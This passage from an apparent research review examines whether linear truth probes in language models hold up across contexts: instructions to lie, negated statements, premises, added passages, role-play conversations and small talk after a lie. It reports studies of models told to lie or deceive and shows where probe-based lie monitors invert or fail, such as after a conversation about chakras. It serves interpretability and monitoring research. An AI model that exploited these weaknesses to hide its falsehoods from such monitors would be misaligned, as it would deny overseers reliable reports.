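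The lying experiment reverses the intended answer between its two conditions, so a probe that transfers between them with 90% accuracy cannot be relying mainly on that answer. But anything about the statement that stays the same under both instructions could still explain the transfer.

Plausibility is the most obvious candidate. Yang and colleagues' example, "Beijing is a city in Serbia", is false and also sounds wrong, because the two names rarely occur together. Campbell and colleagues kept only sentences that a smaller model had judged correctly with high confidence. This probably removed most surprising truths and common misconceptions, the statements needed to distinguish truth from plausibility. If plausibility agreed with truth for 95% of the remaining sentences, a perfect plausibility probe would be 95% accurate in both conditions, which is higher than the best transfer accuracy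 between them.

Language models sometimes rely on plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. As training progressed, the models went back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true. These results come from the models' answers rather than their activations, but they show that easy examples don't determine whether a model will generalize based on truth or plausibility.

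Poulis and colleagues also found direct evidence that a probe can be accurate in early layers without detecting truth. Their probes, trained on affirmative statements, were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but until layer 10 they labeled true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

The arithmetic results of Mallen and colleagues are more reassuring on this point, because a wrong product doesn't sound much worse than the right one. A probe trained on Alice's easy questions still recovered up to 88% of the gap on Bob's hard multiplication problems. But those probes used the earliest informative layer of models fine-tuned on that task, so they aren't evidence about what the heads in the first quarter of Llama-2-70b-chat detect.

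### One change of context

The weakest of the three premises generalizes from two instructions to other contexts. The probe experiment changes only the system prompt, which contains no information about whether the statement is true. Anything an attention head computes only from words outside the system prompt will be the same in both conditions.

More varied instructions add only limited support. Yang and colleagues used 156 lying prompts, so the parallel directions in early layers are unlikely to depend on one phrase. In the ally-and-rival game, Jayabahu took a single final-layer probe from one wording of the instruction to deceive rivals and tested it on 14 other wordings. Its AUROC on rival trials was between 0.875 and 1.000. But all of these tests vary only the instructions about how to answer, not the question or the information the model has.

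Results with other kinds of lies are less encouraging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that, in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on lies that invert the usual expectation has an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Probes transferred between sycophantic lies and ordinary truths much better in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in chat models. Whether a truth direction stays the same across contexts may therefore depend on the model's later training as well as on the context.

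The conclusion also places the representation in the early-to-middle layers, but the failure of honest probes in later layers does not establish this. The two-component model and Jayabahu's game both showed that a probe trained only on honest trials can invert while truth stays readable along another direction. A direction that works under both instructions could therefore exist throughout the model, and the early layers may just be where an honest probe is most likely to find it.

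### Whether the instruction has taken effect

A simpler explanation for the parallel directions is that the instruction has not yet affected the last token in the early layers. If the system prompt did not change that token's activations before layer 9, each statement would have identical activations there in the honest and lying conditions. The truth directions in those layers would then have a cosine of exactly 1, however the model represented truth.

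A researcher could even guarantee this result by putting the instruction after the statement. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the activations at the end of the statement would be the same whether or not the model was then told to lie, and a probe on them would transfer perfectly.

Such a readout could still be useful. It would mean the model evaluates the statement before applying the instruction, so a monitor could read the evaluation at that point. But there would be little reason to expect the readout to work with a context that takes effect earlier, or one that gives the model information about the statement itself.

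In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evidence favours this simpler explanation. Yang and colleagues report that activations in the honest and lying conditions largely overlap in the earliest layers and start to separate at about the same layer as the truth directions. There is no clear stage at which the activations reflect the instruction but the truth directions still match. However, the evidence for overlap comes partly from reading plots, and the two conditions could differ along directions the plots don't show.

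The case for real invariance is better in Llama-2-7b-chat, where a condition offset appears several layers before the truth directions turn, but it covers only a layer or two.

If honest and lying prompts are separable in early layers, the cause may be their wording rather than the instruction to lie. The "deceitful AI" prompt and Meta's standard prompt are entirely different texts, and two honest prompts with different wording might be just as easy to tell apart. Campbell and colleagues also wrote a pair of prompts that differ in a single word, asking for answers in "a truthful manner" or "a lying manner". Training probes on this pair, some to detect truth and others to detect which prompt was used, would show whether any layer encodes the request to lie while the truth directions are still parallel.

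## Negated statements and reworded questions

An instruction to lie doesn't change the statement itself. If the direction that separates true from false statements in the early layers tracks truth, it should still separate them when the statements are changed. The simplest change is to insert "not", which makes a true statement false and a false one true. A probe that detects truth should then give the opposite label, but one that detects something correlated with truth may not.

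### Probes that fail on "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) ran this test on small neural network classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's, rather than on linear probes. It used LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model with 60 layers. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contains few negated statements, so Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of its scientific facts and statements about companies, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained the classifiers on affirmative statements about the dataset's other topics and tested them on the negated ones.

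| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Facts, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Facts, negated, with some negations in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated, with some negations in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

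Five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50% when the training data had no negations. The probes did little better after training on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

Reversing the worst probe's answers would give 63% accuracy, well below its 81% or 82% on affirmative facts, so the failure is not a simple inversion. The failure also occurs in the model's last layers, so reading activations too early can't explain it.

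Marks and Tegmark suggest one feature, which they call "close association", that would lead a probe to do well on affirmative statements and worse than chance on negated ones. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". For affirmative statements about cities, the log probability that Llama-2-70b assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85, compared with −0.63 for the negated versions. For example, the model rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

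### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure by splitting the truth direction into two parts. The general direction t_G points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-dependent direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. They approximate the activation for statement j in dataset i as

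â_ij = μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Here μ_i is the average activation of the dataset. The label τ_ij is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p_i is +1 if the dataset's statements are affirmative and −1 if they are negated.

The training data covers six topics, including the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and each topic has an affirmative and a negated dataset. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct one bare statement at a time and recorded the residual stream at its final token. They used layer 12, where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They chose t_G and t_P to minimize the total squared distance between the approximations and the real activations, a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

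If every dataset contributes equally and has as many true statements as false ones, that solution is simple. Let d_A be the average truth direction for affirmative statements and d_N the one for negated statements. Then

t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 4

t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 4

The two-component model of lying uses the same sum and difference to separate truth from the intended answer. Since d_A = 2(t_G + t_P), a probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up both t_G and t_P, and it fails on negated statements when t_P is larger than t_G.

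The product τp is the truth value the statement would have without any "not". So t_P tracks whether Paris is in France, regardless of what the sentence claims. It does not simply detect negation, which could not separate true statements from false ones because half of the negated statements are true. t_P may reflect a mere association between Paris and France, or a correct judgement of the fact before the model applies the "not".

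Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" give some support to the idea that t_P reflects how closely a statement's terms are associated. Two numbers are equally associated in either order, and the activations for true and false comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P.

On topics left out of the fitting, t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, whether they are affirmative or negated. Along t_P, the AUROC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier that uses t_G together with a polarity direction, which lets it adjust its threshold. They compared it with three other methods, all trained on both affirmative and negated statements.

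| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| t_G with a polarity adjustment | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of averages | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression does just as well, so including negated statements in the training data seems to matter more than separating t_G explicitly. The separation helps more with lies. The lies came from 26 scenarios in which the model played a role, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Each scenario had one version with a reason to lie and one without.

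One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand, and the 93.8% accuracy covers only the 55 clear truths and 49 clear lies among them. Accuracy was 59% on 18 ambiguous lies. A classifier could also score well by detecting the incentive to lie instead of the lie. When the model had an incentive to lie but answered honestly, the classifier was right 82% of the time, though there were only six such replies.

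This success is compatible with a reversal before the model lies. Bürger and colleagues read the activations at the end of the reply, when the lie is already in the text and the model can evaluate it like any other sentence. The lying experiments read the activations before the model answers.

### How the direction changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues found both directions in five other models but analyzed only one layer of each. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of four chat models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b) on nine tasks with 1,000 to 2,000 statements each.

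| Task | What the statements claim |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | One negated fact, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Two facts about cities, joined by "and" |
| F3 | That exactly so many of two listed cities are in a given country |
| F4 | The same for five listed cities |
| F5 | The same for six listed cities and two countries at once |
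| A1, A2, A3 | The result of one, two or three arithmetic operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on F0 are almost perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC is near 0 on the negated statements of F1. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements also work well on negated ones.

To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation between average activations for true and false statements lies along t_G and t_P.

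| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.38 | About 0.1 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |
| 16 | Smaller than t_G's and falling | Larger than t_P's |

These shares give a rough estimate of the angle between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and the shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine at layer 7 is (0.1 − 0.38) / (0.1 + 0.38) = −0.58, an angle of about 126°. At layer 12 the cosine is 0. The inversion at layer 7 is about as incomplete as the late one under lying instructions, where the same model's truth directions are about 117° apart on average.

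Bürger and colleagues found their two directions at layer 12, so the even balance between them partly reflects their choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues regard this balance as a stage the model passes through. Marks and Tegmark had already noticed the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B. The direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it around layer 12, and aligned with it later.

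### Two reversals in opposite order

Affirmative and negated statements have opposite truth directions in earlier layers and matching ones in later layers. The truth directions for the honest and lying conditions change in the reverse order, from matching to opposite. Yang and colleagues measured the lying pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct too, so the two patterns can be compared layer by layer.

| Layers | Affirmative and negated statements | Honest and lying conditions |
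|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | Opposite | Roughly parallel |
| 9–10 | Opposite | Starting to diverge |
| 12 | About orthogonal | Diverging |
| 13–15 | Coming into line | Diverging, and the heads with most effect on the lie act here |
| 16 and later | Aligned | Turning past a right angle |

One sequence of steps would produce both patterns. The model first works out whether the city and the country belong together. It then applies any "not" to get the truth of the statement, and finally applies the instruction to get its intended answer. For affirmative statements in the honest condition, all three results are the same, so a probe trained there follows whichever is strongest at its layer. They come apart in the other conditions:

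| What the probe follows | When the statement is negated | When the model is told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Whether subject and object belong together | Probe inverts | Probe still works |
| Truth of the statement | Probe still works | Probe still works |
| Intended answer | Probe still works | Probe inverts |

This interpretation combines results from separate experiments. Giving negated statements to a lying model would test it. If it is right, a probe trained on honest, affirmative statements should fail on negated ones in the early layers, whether the model is told to be honest or to lie. In the late layers, the probe should fail on every kind of statement when the model lies.

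### What remains of early truth

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions for honest and lying instructions match in nearly the same layers where a probe trained on affirmative statements labels true negated statements false and false ones true. The match in those layers is therefore poor evidence that the model represents truth, because a probe that detected plausibility, or association between the terms in a statement, would transfer between the honest and lying conditions just as well.

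The early layers do contain some knowledge. Even if the early direction is a surface feature, as Poulis and colleagues call it, a model must have learned something about Paris and France to match them. These layers could also contain a weak representation of truth that a probe trained on affirmative statements misses, since t_G already accounts for about a tenth of the truth-related variance at layer 7. But the evidence no longer supports reading the parallel directions themselves as abstract truth.

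The same doubt applies to Llama-2-70b-chat, although the evidence is indirect. Campbell and colleagues used scientific facts from a dataset with few negations, so they could not have seen such an inversion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G catches up with t_P 38% of the way through the model. If the same were true of Llama-2-70b-chat, t_G would catch up around layer 30 of 80. That model's truth directions under honest and lying prompts diverge by layer 23, so the heads where they match would all come before t_G catches up.

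Results from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones, which seem to be better at representing truth the same way across opposite statements. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false "larger than" comparisons separate in the opposite direction from "smaller than" comparisons in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

### The middle layers

A probe trained on honest, affirmative statements is most likely to detect truth in layers where it works both on negated statements and when the model is told to lie. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may have no layer where both pairs of truth directions (honest and lying, affirmative and negated) are parallel, because the lying direction starts to turn at layer 9 and the probes are still inverted on negated statements at layer 10. If a positive cosine for both pairs is enough, there is probably a narrow band from just after layer 12 to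 around layer 15, or about 38% to 47% of the way through the model. The upper limit is a guess, since it depends on where the cosine between the honest and lying directions falls below 0.

This band depends on how the probe was trained. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can use t_G. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on both honest and deceptive trials kept working in the late layers, so training on varied conditions may matter more than finding the right layer.

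Some models may not have such a band. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Layer | Successful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12 and 13 | 0 of 6 |
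| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 12 and 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 33 | 6 of 6 |

In Llama-2-7b-chat, the honest and lying truth directions start to diverge around layers 13 to 15. At layer 13, probes trained on affirmative statements still fail on negated ones for every topic, so there may be no layer where the probes work on negated statements and the two directions are still similar.

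Bao and colleagues argue that failures like those Levinstein and Herrmann found come from the model rather than the probe, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Their results fit this, but they tested only one layer per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer is close to where t_G and t_P are equally strong, so mixed results are unsurprising there, and a slightly later layer might have given better ones. Layer choice is a less convincing explanation for LLaMA 30b, where the probes failed even near the end of the model.

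These results concern facts the model can look up. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to count or calculate, its activations separate true from false later and less well. Probes trained on F3, where the model can check just two cities, reach an AUROC of about 1.0 on their own task but only 0.57 on F4, which requires counting among five. Even probes trained on F4 reach only 0.82 on it, and the drop already appears with lists of three cities. At layer 12, inside or just before the band where facts pass both tests, the model has barely begun to separate right from wrong answers to single arithmetic operations (A1), with an AUROC of about 0.65. By layer 25, a probe trained on A1 averages 0.96 on F0 to F2, so the direction for simple sums has much in common with the one for facts. But probes trained on two operations stay below 0.65 when tested on three.

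### With and without a question

The layers in the negation and lying experiments may not correspond exactly, because the prompts differ. Poulis and colleagues tested negation on bare statements, whereas both Campbell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true. To measure the effect of asking, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then compared the resulting truth directions with those for the bare statements. For the factual tasks F0 to F2, the directions with and without the question became almost orthogonal. For counting and arithmetic, they were also dissimilar in the early and middle layers but became more similar in the last ones.

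By contrast, differently worded questions gave truth directions that agreed closely with each other. The wordings included a request for "TRUE or FALSE" and the question "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" The literal answer to that question is "yes" for any statement, but the model may treat it as a request to say whether the statement is true.

Poulis and colleagues attribute the change to the instruction to evaluate the statement. Their own control experiments suggest a different emphasis:

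| Before the statement | After the statement | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low, almost orthogonal for facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same as with "Answer:" |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question |
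| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question |

The question alone makes little difference when one reads the activation at the statement's full stop. Most of the change comes from reading a later token, where the model is about to answer, and the question adds to that change. So asking about a statement does not seem to change much how the model represents its truth. This is modest evidence that the representation at the end of the statement is context-invariant, though only for a change that adds no information about the facts.

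After the word "Answer", the truth direction probably partly reflects the answer the model intends to give. The reworded questions can't settle this, because "yes" or "true" means that the statement is true in all of them. Asking whether the statement is false would settle it, because "yes" would then mean that the statement is false.

This limits what we can conclude from the similarity between the honest and lying conditions. Campbell et al. and Yang et al. each asked the same question in both conditions. Both therefore compared prompts that call for a verdict on the statement, and such prompts tend to share a truth direction even when their wording differs. We would need the cosine similarity between the truth directions from two differently worded honest prompts as a baseline to tell how much of the similarity in the earlier layers is specific to honesty and lying.

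Even if the directions found with two question prompts match, the model may also use a different direction when it isn't asked a question. To test this, a researcher could train a probe on affirmative and negated statements with no question attached, then apply it under honest and lying instructions. Reading the activations both at the end of the statement and just before the answer would show whether the probe fails because of the lie or because of the token at which the activations are read.

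## Added passages, premises and conversations

People usually give a language model other text before a statement, such as a document, some facts or a long conversation. The experiments so far changed the instruction, the polarity of the statement or the question around it. Poulis and colleagues found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness significantly changes the truth direction. A context-invariant representation of truth would also have to stay the same when other text comes before the statement.

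### When the verdict should change

Earlier text should sometimes change whether a model represents a sentence as true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "In New York, days are shortest in December", which a model should normally represent as true. If the text before it says that December is not during the winter for New York, a reader could take this as the start of an imaginary scenario in which the sentence is false. Likewise, "Paris is in Italy" is true within an agreed fiction that puts Paris there.

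Sensitivity to context is a fault only when the added text has no bearing on whether the statement is true. For example, a paragraph about whales has no bearing on where Paris is, and neither does a user who insists, without giving a reason, that it is in Italy.

Even when a premise is relevant, a model can reasonably respond to it in more than one way. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 if some premise is true and 0.1 if it is false, and gives the premise itself a probability of 0.95. If the model accepts what the text states about the premise, the claim gets 0.9 when the text affirms the premise and 0.1 when the text denies it. Schouten and colleagues call this a conditional belief. If the model uses its own probability for the premise instead, the claim gets 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 whether the text affirms or denies the premise, which they call a marginal belief.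 If the model ignores the premise altogether, its probability for the claim is a prior belief.

Strict context-invariance would require a prior belief, which isn't always what a monitor needs. For example, a readout used to check whether a model is misreporting a document should take the document into account.

### Premises that bear on a claim

Schouten and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b. Many of the claims in their prompts come from school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Each prompt first labels some premises correct or incorrect, for instance that New York is in the northern hemisphere. It then labels one of the two answers correct or incorrect, and the researchers read the activations at the full stop that follows.

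Some probes were trained on prompts without premises and others on prompts with affirmed premises. The table shows the average probability that the probes for Llama-2-7b assigned to an answer, first with the premises affirmed and then with the same premises denied.

| Probe | Layer | Answer the premises support | Answer the premises contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 16 | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.41 |
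| Difference of averages, trained without premises | 19 | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.31 → 0.46 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 18 | 0.92 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.40 |
| Difference of averages, trained with premises | 14 | 0.86 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.49 |

The probes in the first two rows were trained without premises, yet denying the premises moved their output the appropriate way by 0.15 to 0.19. The direction that separates true from false answers without premises therefore also reflects claims in the preceding text. For these questions, the probes' output is more like a belief conditional on the premises than a marginal one.

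Schouten and colleagues also looked for layers in Llama-2-7b where a probe beats chance but the premises don't affect its output, and there do not seem to be any. This counts against an early stage at which the model represents the truth of the claim alone. These premises should affect whether the claim is judged true, so the probes' sensitivity to them isn't a fault.

The faults appear with irrelevant premises. The researchers replaced the letters of each premise with random ones, or used premises that annotators had not selected as support for the answer. They then measured

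error = |p(with irrelevant premise) − p(alone)| / |p(with real premise) − p(alone)|

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the answer. An ideal probe would score 0. The logistic probe trained without premises scored 1.04 with random letters and 0.90 with unselected premises. Training with premises lowered these errors to 0.52 and 0.58. A score near 1 doesn't mean that nonsense is as persuasive as evidence, because the measure counts shifts in either direction and becomes large whenever the real premise has little effect. But random letters should have no effect at all.

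Probes make another kind of error on a second dataset, of picture captions. The text calls a caption such as "Four children are playing in some water" correct or incorrect, and then makes a claim such as "The children are wet". In Llama-2-7b, a logistic probe trained without captions gave claims that the caption supports an average probability of 0.67 when the text called the caption correct and 0.71 when the text called it incorrect. People can often guess the right label in this dataset from the claim alone, and Schouten and colleagues think the probe picked up some of the patterns that make this possible. The probe may also have responded to the association between water and being wet, much as probes in early layers respond to the association between Paris and France.

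For the causal test, the researchers used Llama-2-13b and moved the activations for affirmed premises in layers 8 to 14 towards "false", by the distance between the average true and false activations. The probability the probe gave to supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted answers rose. This is evidence that the model uses a premise's position along the truth direction when it processes a later sentence. The effect is modest for a shift that should turn a true premise into a false one. They also measured it with a probe on the later sentence, not in the model's answers.

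The way models learn to represent truth may explain some of this sensitivity. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. The model learns to separate true from false statements because doing so helps it predict the text. If large models learn about truth in a similar way, we would expect the sentences before a statement to affect how the model represents it, even when those sentences are about something else.

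### Passages that accompany a statement

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far a passage rotates the truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. The statements included political and scientific claims paired with fact-checking evidence, claims about films paired with plot summaries, and general claims paired with passages that agreed with or contradicted what the models had learned in training.

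For each statement, they wrote four prompts. The prompts told the model to support or refute the statement, with or without the passage. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and labelled it "true" if the requested completion was correct and "false" if it was not. The truth vector v for a statement is the "true" activation minus the "false" one, and the angle between the vectors with and without the passage is

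θ = arccos( v_with · v_without / (|v_with| |v_without|) )

They calculated θ for each statement and averaged the angles. In all four models, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal in the early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, though never parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, θ started to fall around layer 9 of 32 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In the two smallest models, θ started to fall at layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum at layers 20 to 25.

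In the later layers, θ stayed flat for most datasets, but it rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen for political claims and for passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge. θ was also consistently larger for contradicting passages than for agreeing ones. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the passage and the model's stored knowledge continue to compete in these layers.

#### What the angle measures

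The name "truth vector" is misleading here, because θ does not depend on which statements are true. For a true statement, v is the activation for supporting it minus the activation for refuting it. For a false statement, the subtraction is reversed, both with and without the passage. Reversing both vectors does not change the angle between them, so random truth labels would give the same θ.

θ therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement on request. If the model represents whether its completion is correct, that will be part of the difference, but so will the answer that the prompt prescribes. This is the same confusion between truth and the intended answer that arises when a model lies.

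Averaging the angles also makes the directions look less alike than averaging the vectors would. Suppose each vector has a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 2 specific to its prompt. If the specific parts are unrelated, the cosine for each statement is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, an angle of 78°. Averaging the vectors over many statements first, as Yang and colleagues did for d_H and d_L, would cancel most of the specific parts and leave two nearly parallel directions. A mixture of angles near 0° and near 180° would also average about 90°, and the early angles do seem to vary more from statement to statement than the later ones.

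So the right angles in the early layers are weak evidence that a passage changes how the model represents truth there. Adarsh and colleagues think "truth" may mean little in those layers, where their probes were usually inaccurate. Those probes did use the truth labels, and their accuracy often peaked in the middle layers.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors with and without a passage start to converge at about the layer where the honest and lying truth directions start to diverge. Both changes could start there because the last token is beginning to receive the instruction about how to answer. In earlier layers, supporting and refuting a statement may differ only in incidental ways.

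#### Relevant and random passages

Adarsh and colleagues compared the real passages with five kinds of irrelevant text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages that belonged to other statements. The table shows how much more or less the real passages turned the vector than irrelevant text did at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each range covers all five kinds of irrelevant text.

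| Real passage | Turn compared with irrelevant text |
|---|---|
| Contradicts what the model knows | 13.0° to 22.4° more |
| Political fact checks | 11.8° to 13.9° more |
| Scientific fact checks | 2.6° to 7.1° more |
| Film summaries | 1.1° to 7.1° more |
| Geographical fact checks | 0.7° to 6.9° more |
| Agrees with what the model knows | From 10.3° less to 2.5° more |
| Summaries of legal bills | 0.2° to 1.7° less |
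| Company descriptions | 2.9° to 10.9° less |

A contradicting passage has the largest effect, as it should if the model takes the passage into account. But the last row implies that some irrelevant text turned the vector by at least 10.9°, since an angle can't be negative. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, real passages often turned the vector no more than irrelevant text did. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models instead represent relevance in the vector's length, which was usually greater with real passages.

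The researchers kept only statements for which the model followed the instruction in all four prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so only about half the time with a contradicting passage, and 41% of the time with an agreeing one. So the largest effect in the table comes from a selected set of cases.

### Conversations in which the model plays a role

A conversation can reverse the truth direction for some questions and leave it almost unchanged for others. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They trained logistic probes on yes-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied each question with both answers. They read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", so the probe scores a given answer whether or not the model would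 have chosen it. Their main measure is

margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round overall.

The first prompt announced "opposite day", on which the model must give the opposite of every real answer. After this announcement and two examples, the margin became negative, and the model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers also inverted. The same happened in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly. This reversal resembles the one under lying instructions, but it appears at an answer already in the text, so it can't be only preparation for the next word.

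For the remaining experiments, the researchers trained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so it could no longer rely on anything that prompt reverses. They replayed two existing conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows how accurately the model itself answered questions before and after each conversation.

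| Questions | No earlier conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The probe followed the same pattern, with a margin that stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Training the probe on opposite day did not prevent this, since a probe trained without opposite day gave similar results. The reversal also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script.

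The chakras result is the clearer failure, because a conversation about chakras doesn't change the facts about them. The question "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) has no agreed answer for a language model, although Lampinen and colleagues count a denial as factual. The model might be treating the chakras conversation as a game in which the character's claims count as true, but a monitor meant to detect what is true of the world would still get the wrong answer.

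Other conversations support this role-play interpretation. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, Gemma's representations switched back and forth as it took each side. After the chakras conversation, the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies. The margin then moved back towards the factual side but stayed negative. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that such changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge.

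Stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin for questions on that topic barely changed. A story about a language model with the same name becoming conscious had somewhat more effect. The effect seems to depend less on whether the text contains falsehoods than on whether the model has apparently asserted them as its own. Mallen and colleagues found that changing a name in the prompt left their truth direction mostly intact, but a name alone gives a model much less of a role to play.

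The reversal was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, so these results don't establish that size itself causes the reversal.

Lampinen and colleagues infer that a probe validated on short prompts may have a different meaning later in a conversation. A monitor that stops the model whenever the probe detects a falsehood would let false claims about chakras through. Steering had a similar problem. Adding the same direction before the model answered made it say "yes" more often in an empty context but less often after the chakras conversation. After the conversation about consciousness, the direction worked roughly as intended.

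These conclusions rest on only a few conversations. The probes use activations from after the answer, so they do not show whether the reversed representation causes the model's false answers. Still, a misplaced threshold or the prompt's unusual length can't easily explain why the reversal occurs for only some topics, since either would have affected the general questions too.

### Text after a lie

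Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether a direction learned from bare statements works in ordinary conversations. They turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short exchanges in three formats, each ending with a true or false reply from the assistant. They then made longer versions by adding small talk after the reply. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and always read the activation at the last token.

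Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead did not solve the problem. The researchers had centred the activations for each format and topic, so a difference in mean activation between conditions can't explain the poor transfer.

The small talk cannot have changed how the model represented the lie when it occurred, because a token's activations never depend on later tokens. It only changed where the researchers read the activations. At the end of small talk, there is little reason for the model to represent whether an earlier reply was true. This is a practical problem for a lie detector, but it is hardly evidence against a context-invariant representation at the statement itself.

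Ichmoukhamedov and Martens improved transfer considerably by ending every conversation with an instruction to consider whether it contains truth or lies. A control instruction to give the number of letters in the conversation also helped, but less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having every prompt end the same way, and the rest probably comes from making the model return to the lie. The first instruction slightly reduced transfer among the short formats.

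### Layers at which the direction held

These experiments don't show that truth is independent of context specifically in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a passage changes the measured direction least near layer 15, close to the layers where probes may pass both the negation and lying tests. However, that measurement does not isolate truth from other features. The table gives the layers for each kind of context.

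| Context | Model | Where the direction held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompanying passage | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Most similar near layer 15 of 32, but never parallel | Nearly orthogonal before about layer 9, and further apart again in later layers for political claims and contradicting passages |
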